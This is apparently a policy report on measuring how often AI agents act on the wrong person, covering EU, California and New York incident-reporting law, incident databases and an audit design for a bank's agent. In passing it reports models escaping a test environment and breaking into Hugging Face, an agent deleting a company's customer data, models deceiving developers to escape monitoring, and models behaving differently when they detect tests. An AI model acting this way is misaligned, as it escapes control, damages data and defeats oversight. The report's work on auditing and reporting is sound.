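The EU's data protection law, which is older than the AI Act, may capture one kind of agent error better than the Act does. It requires organisations to record personal data breaches, which can include sending one customer's details to another. If a bank's agent emailed a customer's details to the wrong Daniel, the bank would have to document the error once somebody noticed. But the bank would probably label it a "data breach", and the entry might not mention that an agent had confused two people.

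The Act separately requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this to the public and to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that the requirement may not cover similar ones in future. The Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

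### California and New York count catastrophes

In July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have since passed on the most powerful models.

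California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

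Critical safety incidents include losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if someone dies or is injured as a result. They also include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk involves a single incident in which more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property is lost or damaged.

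One blocked card is nowhere near this threshold. Even if each wrongly blocked customer lost $10,000, it would take a very large error to reach it:

- $1,000,000,000 ÷ $10,000 = 100,000 customers

The model would also have to do, without meaningful human oversight, something the law lists, such as an act that would be theft if a human did it. Blocking the wrong cards by mistake probably would not qualify, however many customers it affected.

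An ordinary wrongful arrest would not count either. The facial recognition software that police use is very unlikely to be a frontier model, and a night in jail is not in itself a bodily injury. Even if police used a frontier model and injured the person they arrested, the developer would have to report the injury only if it resulted from something on the law's list, such as a loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought the act close to California's law. The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The definitions quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest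 AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) include the same thresholds of 50 people and a billion dollars.

| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | One wrongly blocked account | One wrongful arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days | Almost certainly not reportable | Probably not reportable under the draft guidance, unless the person dies or suffers serious harm to their health |
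| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | Not reportable | Not reportable, except perhaps after a death or injury from loss of control |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Not reportable | As in California |

Neither state law requires a bank, a shop or a police force to report anything merely because it uses an agent. In California, members of the public can report critical safety incidents, but they have to explain why the incident qualifies as one. The state office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

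Outsiders can't use public records requests to see the reports in either state. CalMatters (2025) notes that California will share them with legislators and the governor, and may first remove anything that companies call a trade secret. As with the terrorist watchlist, totals are much safer to release than full reports. A detailed report of a security failure could help an attacker, and confidentiality may encourage developers to be frank. California does plan to publish an annual report to the legislature, first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A report of no critical safety incidents would not show how many people agents had misidentified.

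Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters, so it would be unfair to call them failures on that account. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies the high threshold as a limitation even for preventing disasters, and adds that it is unclear what will happen after a company files a report. New York has at least begun to staff its enforcement. Its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

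### What the incident databases collect

Two public collections include incidents much less serious than those the laws cover. Editors of the AI Incident Database write entries based mostly on published reports. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects and classifies incidents from news stories around the world. Both help people learn how AI systems fail, but they depend on journalists. Like the lists of wrongful arrests, they therefore miss most people whose cases never became public.

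People can submit unpublished cases to the AI Incident Database as "variants", which are incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one. The database groups variants under the original incident instead of listing them separately, so a bank's hundredth misdirected message could be recorded without increasing the incident count.

Facial recognition cases show how hard it would be to count victims from these collections. Randal Quran Reid appears in three entries of the AI Incident Database. Incident 515 covers his own arrest, while Incidents 815 and 896 are "collective" entries based on two Washington Post investigations.

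| Entry | People it covers |
|---|---|
| A Detroit arrest in January 2020 | Almost certainly Robert Williams |
| 515 | Randal Quran Reid |
| 815 | Reid, Francisco Arteaga and others without names |
| 816 | Arteaga |
| 896 | At least eight people, including Williams and Reid |

These five entries cover at least nine people, so counting entries undercounts them. Adding up the people in each entry gives at least thirteen, because some people appear in more than one. The editors include cross-references in the collective entries, so a reader could remove some of the duplicates by hand.

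The details in the AI Incident Database are not always reliable enough for matching records by name and date. Entry 896 dates Williams's arrest to 2022, two years late, so a program might conclude that Detroit police had wrongly arrested him twice. Entry 815 lists Reid as arrested in Louisiana "despite never visiting the state", which can't be right.

The labels are inconsistent too. Software classified one of the collective entries under "lack of capability or robustness" and the other under "unequal performance across groups". Neither label would help someone find every misidentification.

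The OECD's monitor has a similar problem. One incident in its records, *AI Misidentification Leads to False Arrests and Wrongful Detentions in U.S. Policing*, covers both a Tennessee grandmother, evidently Angela Lipps, and a Baltimore student whom an AI camera wrongly flagged for carrying a gun. The camera was wrong about what the student was carrying, so a count of people mistaken for someone else should include only Lipps.

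Another entry, OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US*, counts eight wrongful arrests reported by The Washington Post as a single incident. Its AI-generated summary attributes all eight to misidentification by the software, although the software had correctly recognised one of the people arrested, Jason Vernau. The summary acknowledges that the full extent of such arrests is unknown because police have to disclose so little.

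Agents' mistakes will probably be even harder to find in the news, because a blocked card may produce only two phone calls and an apology, while a wrongful arrest can produce a court file, a lawsuit and body-camera footage.

### What developers and deployers publish

Developers publish far more about how their systems perform in tests than about the people those systems harm in use. California's law reinforces this habit. When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses, supported languages and any general restrictions on its use. The largest companies must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. These requirements don't include publishing how many people their earlier models have harmed.

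Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 deployed agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that most developers shared little information about safety, evaluations or effects on society. Better documentation would help buyers compare agents, but it would not be a record of harm. An agent might choose the right customer 999 times in 1,000 in a test with tidy, invented records, but do much worse in a real database full of old addresses and misspelt names.

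Company disclosures about harm from AI systems in use tend to concern single, dramatic failures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Meta confirmed its data leak. These disclosures are valuable, but they cover only incidents the company noticed and chose, or felt obliged, to discuss.

Even good monitoring might not be designed to find misidentifications, since developers often watch mainly for misuse or for models that evade control. Outsiders also have trouble judging how good the monitoring is. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in October 2026 that Anthropic's monitoring seemed weaker than public evidence suggested. It based this partly on examples that it left out of the public version of its review.

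Deployers know more about the people affected, but they have less reason to publish what they know. A bank that announced how often its agent had blocked the wrong card would look worse than a competitor that had never checked. California's law also requires frontier developers to publish a way to contact them. That could help a victim who knows which company made the model, but the bank's customer probably knows only the bank's name.

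### How far the comparison with police and credit bureaus goes

As with a credit alert, the person an agent misidentifies often has no say in which system the organisation uses. PocketOS chose to use a coding agent, but its customers, whose data the agent deleted, may not have known the agent existed.

Responsibility is divided in a similar way. Anthropic made the model behind the agent that deleted PocketOS's data, Cursor built the agent, and PocketOS used it. If such an agent confused two people, news of the mistake could get lost between the companies, as it did between Maryland's police forces and the bank.

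AI agents differ most from detectives and airline clerks in the records they can leave. A detective who decides that two photographs show the same woman leaves no record of how they reached that conclusion. An airline clerk who clears a false match would have to stop and write it down. An agent's operator can automatically save each search the agent made, the records it found, the one it chose and what it did next, so the effort of writing things down is a poor excuse for having no record.

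A company may delete an agent's log to save money or protect customers' privacy, or because its lawyers worry about what the log contains. In the EU, the AI Office can order the companies it supervises to keep the data it needs to check whether they have obeyed the AI Act. When agents from several companies work together, each company may have only its own part of the log.

A complete log also does not label the mistake. The bank's log would show that the agent found two Daniel Okafors and blocked one man's card, just as it would if the agent had chosen correctly. When the wrong Daniel calls to ask why his card doesn't work, an employee may unblock it and close the call. The bank would then have records of the agent's action and the complaint, but not of the fact that one caused the other.

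## How could an operator of AI agents measure how often they act on the wrong person?

A bank can measure how often its AI agent acts on the wrong customer by checking a random sample of the agent's actions to see whom each one should have affected. Complaints, reversed actions and tests with invented customers will reveal more errors and help explain them, but they can't give an error rate for all of the agent's work.

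### What the log has to show

If the agent that blocked the wrong Daniel Okafor's card logged only "card blocked, customer 2207", an auditor can't tell from the log whether that was the right customer. A more useful log would include the following.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Request | An email reporting a stolen card, and the sender's address |
| People the agent found | Customers 1184 and 2207, both named Daniel Okafor |
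| Person it chose | Customer 2207 |
| Details that matched | Name only |
| Action | Blocked the card |
| Later events | Customer 2207 rang two hours later, and an employee unblocked the card |

An auditor could look up the sender's address, see that it belongs to customer 1184, and label the error. The last row connects the complaint to the action that caused it.

When several agents share a task, each has to pass on its evidence as well as its conclusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every agent's actions, messages to other agents and relevant context. It also recommends giving each running copy of an agent its own identifier, which would let the bank find everything else a faulty copy did.

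Other research on identifiers is about tracing an agent to its owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes ways to link an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this from outside by planting distinctive codes in material that agents would read. When the operator did not filter the codes out, a search of the model vendor's logs found every one. This could help a stranger who receives a confusing message from an unknown company's agent. It doesn't help the bank much, because it already knows whose agent it was and needs to know whom the agent should have acted on. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether agent identifiers and audit logs will work at scale.

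Reading logs reveals errors that don't show up in a record of success or failure, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used software to search agents' logs from three sets of test tasks, and found agents doing things that would be disastrous in real use, such as booking a flight with the wrong credit card, an error similar to acting on the wrong person.

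Logs reveal these errors only if someone reads them. The software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and relied on reviewing the results afterwards. Developers can check a result by running the program, but a reviewer may see nothing wrong with a mistakenly blocked card until its owner tries to pay.

### A random audit and the rule of three

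Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank's agent takes 10 million actions a month. Auditors check 3,000 of them at random, most of which no monitor flagged, and find that all of them affected the right person. The agent's error rate could still be above zero, because a sample of that size can miss rare errors.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons who reported no complications that if something has not happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3 ÷ *n*. This is often called the rule of three.

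- Highest plausible error rate: 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%
- Wrong actions a month at that rate: 10,000,000 × 0.1% = 10,000

The rule works because an agent with an error rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of passing the audit (0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%). The 10,000 is a ceiling, so the true number could be far lower, even zero. To lower the ceiling to 100 wrong actions a month, the bank would have to audit 300,000 actions.

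The upper limit on the rate depends on how many actions the auditors check and hardly at all on how many the agent took. A small company therefore needs about 3,000 checks, as the bank does, to support the same claim about its rate.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they see. People looking for something rare tend to answer "no" more often and so miss more cases, according to *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026). The bank could measure how many errors its auditors miss by slipping known errors into their files. If the auditors caught only 80% of these, the 3,000 checks would be equivalent to 2,400, and the ceiling would rise to 12,500 wrong actions.

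### Checking risky actions more often

The bank could use the log to separate out the actions for which the agent found more than one possible person. Suppose there are 200,000 of these a month, and 2,000 of them affect the wrong person. Suppose also that the agent never affects the wrong person in its other actions, though the bank doesn't know this.

A simple random sample of 3,000 would include only about 60 of the ambiguous actions and would have a 55% chance of containing no errors. A single error in the sample would raise the estimate from zero to 3,333, because of how many actions each sampled one represents.

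The bank could instead divide its 3,000 checks equally between the two groups. A typical result would be:

| Group | Actions a month | Audited | Errors found | Actions each audited one represents | Estimated wrong actions | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one possible person | 200,000 | 1,500 | 15 | 133 | 2,000 | 1,100 to 3,300 |
| One possible person | 9,800,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 6,533 | 0 | 0 to 19,600 |

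Without the weights, 15 errors in 3,000 checks would look like a rate of 0.5%, or 50,000 wrong actions a month, which is 25 times too many. The weighted estimate has a standard error (roughly, how far it typically falls from the truth) of about 500 wrong actions, compared with about 2,600 under simple random sampling.

The drawback, shown in the second row, is that auditors have now checked only 1,500 of the ordinary actions, so the ceiling for that group is 19,600. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining upper limits like these compounds their pessimism, so the bank can't just add the two to get an overall ceiling. It could, however, pool its audits over time. After a year of clean monthly audits, it would have checked 18,000 ordinary actions, and the ceiling would be about 1,600 a month. This works only if the agent and the customer database have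 stayed much the same, which is doubtful when companies update such software every few weeks.

Actions that are hard to undo also deserve extra checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen actions by agents running on its models and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. If the bank's agent were similar, a simple random audit of 3,000 actions would include only about 24 irreversible ones.

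The best evidence for weighting comes from ordinary classification software. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested it at Amazon on six datasets. They divided the cases into groups and, within each group, favoured those that looked most likely to be errors. On a company dataset where 0.44% of the software's answers were wrong, 500 checks chosen this way were as informative as about 3,200 random ones, a 6.3-fold advantage. With 2,500 checks, the advantage fell to 4.5-fold. On a small breast cancer dataset, favouring suspicious cases without first dividing them into groups did no better than random sampling.

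Weighted estimates can also be far off when errors are very rare. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that some estimates were far below the true count, while others were far above it because one failure had turned up where few cases were sampled. In the bank's audit, a single error found among the sampled ordinary actions would add 6,533 to the estimate.

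The bank could use the agent's own confidence scores to form the groups. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimate is valid even if the agent is badly overconfident, as long as auditors sample at random within each group and weight each group's results by its size. Poor confidence scores only make the audit less efficient.

### Reversals, complaints and invented customers

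The bank could adapt the hospitals' search for cancelled and re-entered orders. It would look for cases in which staff unblocked one customer's card and soon blocked another's, then ring both customers to check. It would probably need a longer time window than the hospitals, because a doctor may notice a mistake within minutes, but the wrong Daniel may not try to use his card for days. The bank should also look for people the agent has wrongly affected twice, because a repeat suggests that staff reversed the first action without fixing the confusion that caused it.

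Complaints can reveal errors that the company has not noticed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises companies to let users report unexpected behaviour and to connect each report to the agent's log. But the person affected may not be a user or customer. If a debt collector's agent texts someone who now has a debtor's old phone number, that person may have no account through which to report the mistake, so the message itself could include a reference number and a way to say "this isn't me".

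Many people still won't complain. The reasons include burdensome forms and not knowing that they can report a problem, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST study based on three workshops and 87 papers. The company also has to pool the complaints it does receive. Many reporting systems don't do this and seem to have had limited impact beyond the reports themselves, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025).

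The bank could test the agent with invented customers, so that it always knows which customer is the right one. It could create pairs with the same name and similar birth dates, send requests from one of each pair, and count how often the agent acts on the other. Secure Flight's testers used invented passengers in much the same way. The tests would also show how often the agent refuses to act for the right person, an error that would not appear in an audit of completed actions.

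However, the results apply only to the invented customers. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) warns that finding no failures in generated data does not show that there are none in real use. Rao and colleagues note that some AI models can detect when they are being tested, and these models may then behave differently. The bank should therefore publish its test results separately from its audit.

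### How a falling count can hide more errors

Suppose the agent's wrong actions rise from 2,000 to 3,000 a month just as the bank replaces its telephone line with a chatbot. If the share of victims who manage to complain falls from 5% to 2%, complaints will drop from 100 to 60. Automatic flags can also fall while errors rise, if the bank raises the monitor's threshold or the agent starts making a kind of mistake the monitor wasn't built to detect.

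Something like this happened at Meta, the owner of Facebook, after it loosened its content rules in January 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) announced that the company had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. The campaign group SMEX objected that this was partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Meta took down less content that quarter, yet the prevalence of violent and graphic material on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Judging by removals alone, such material would have seemed to be getting rarer. Meta could detect the rise because it also estimates how common such material is on the site.

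Estimates of that kind can also change because the way they are measured has changed. In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta attributed increases in several kinds of harmful content largely to better training and other changes in how its reviewers worked. In its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta said it would start using AI tools for the measurement, which could shift the figures again. A bank that changes its audit method should run the old and new methods on the same sample for a month or two, so that readers can tell how much of any change is real.

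The error rate also depends on the denominator. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta calculated that about one in ten of its removals was a mistake, but that it had wrongly removed fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted. Both figures are useful, so the bank could likewise publish wrong-person errors as a share of card blocks and as a share of all actions, along with the number of actions audited and errors found in each group.

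### Privacy, doubtful cases and cost

A log of everybody an agent considered is sensitive, and it includes people like the second Daniel, who had nothing to do with the request. The bank can reduce the risk by storing customer numbers instead of names, restricting access and deleting entries after a fixed period. It could also keep the full evidence only for actions it had randomly selected for audit. The bank could still estimate its error rate, but the evidence would be gone for most people who complained.

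Privacy limits can also make an agent's actions harder to check. Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the actions in its study, and those limits prevented it from inspecting the underlying data by hand. It also had no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent, so it could not see what happened after an action. A bank is better placed to do both because it already holds its customers' records and can see whether somebody later unblocked the card.

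Auditors who read only the agent's log may repeat its mistake, as the Maryland detectives did when they all started from the same facial recognition match. Auditors need evidence the agent didn't use, such as a phone call to the customer. Even then, they won't always be able to establish who the right person was, and when errors are rare, these unresolved cases can matter more than the errors. If auditors found no errors but could not settle 60 of the 3,000 cases, the share of wrong actions in the sample could be anything from zero to 2%. The bank should report those 60 as unresolved instead of counting them as correct.

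At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks a month would take 500 hours, or about three full-time employees. That is not much for a bank whose agent takes 10 million actions, though it would be a heavy burden for a small shop.

An AI reviewer could do some of the work. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) had a model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judge whether agents' sessions had failed, and it was right 81.56% of the time. Combining its judgements with a random audit reduced the number of verified labels needed by about 70%, but the method needed 8,943 sessions, compared with 3,045 when every label was correct. The bank would still need the audit, because a reviewer that was wrong 18% of the time would mislabel about 1.8 million of its 10 million actions, making a few thousand real errors very hard to find.

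Lawyers may raise the harder objection that an audit gives victims evidence to use in court. In their review, Rao and colleagues found that legal exposure was one of the reasons for secrecy. Aviation has dealt with a similar fear for half a century.

### Protected reporting in aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood air traffic control near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board (NASA, 2021).

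The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it as a neutral third party, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA finds out by other means. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

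NASA removes names from the reports, destroys the originals, and says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity. By the end of 2023, the system had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert that year, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross so pilots would not mistake a closed area for one in use.

The reports are useful for revealing hazards but cannot provide an error rate, because people choose whether to submit them. A reference entry, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that users often mistake them for a statistically valid dataset. The number of reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel, so the drop does not show that flying became safer.

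A similar scheme for AI agents could let the employee who unblocks a card report the mistake to a neutral body, which might notice that agents at several banks were confusing the same kinds of records. The scheme would need a different legal promise, because the FAA can waive its own penalties, but a bank is probably more worried about lawsuits, which a regulator cannot waive. Legislators could keep the reports out of court while still letting victims use the bank's ordinary records. They could also exclude cases of serious harm, as the aviation scheme excludes accidents.

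### Outside auditors and untested methods

An outside auditor would make the bank's figures more believable if the auditor chooses the sample. A company that selects which actions to show the auditor can pass almost any audit. The auditor should also contact some of the affected people directly and be free to publish the result.

Few agents receive much outside scrutiny yet. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented third-party testing for only three of 30 agents, and 12 of the 30 gave users either no way to monitor usage or only a notice when they reached a limit. Governments can monitor agents less directly by analysing the tools that agents can use, as *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) did with 177,436 publicly available tools. This shows what agents can do, such as send emails or make payments, but not whether they act on the right person.

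Most parts of the scheme have a record in other fields, but the evidence for agents is thin.

| Method | Evidence from elsewhere | Evidence for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted random audits | Amazon's tests on classification software | Early experiments on failures in general, not on wrong-person errors |
| Searching for reversed actions | Hospitals' counts of wrong-patient orders | Apparently untested |
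| Invented identities | Secure Flight's tests before launch | Tests with invented tasks are common, but few seem to use near-identical people |
| Searching detailed logs | Hospital order logs | Found serious errors in test tasks |
| Protected reporting | Aviation since 1976 | Apparently untested |

The random audit would be the easiest to try first. A bank that already keeps its agent's logs could pick 3,000 of last month's actions at random and start calling customers.
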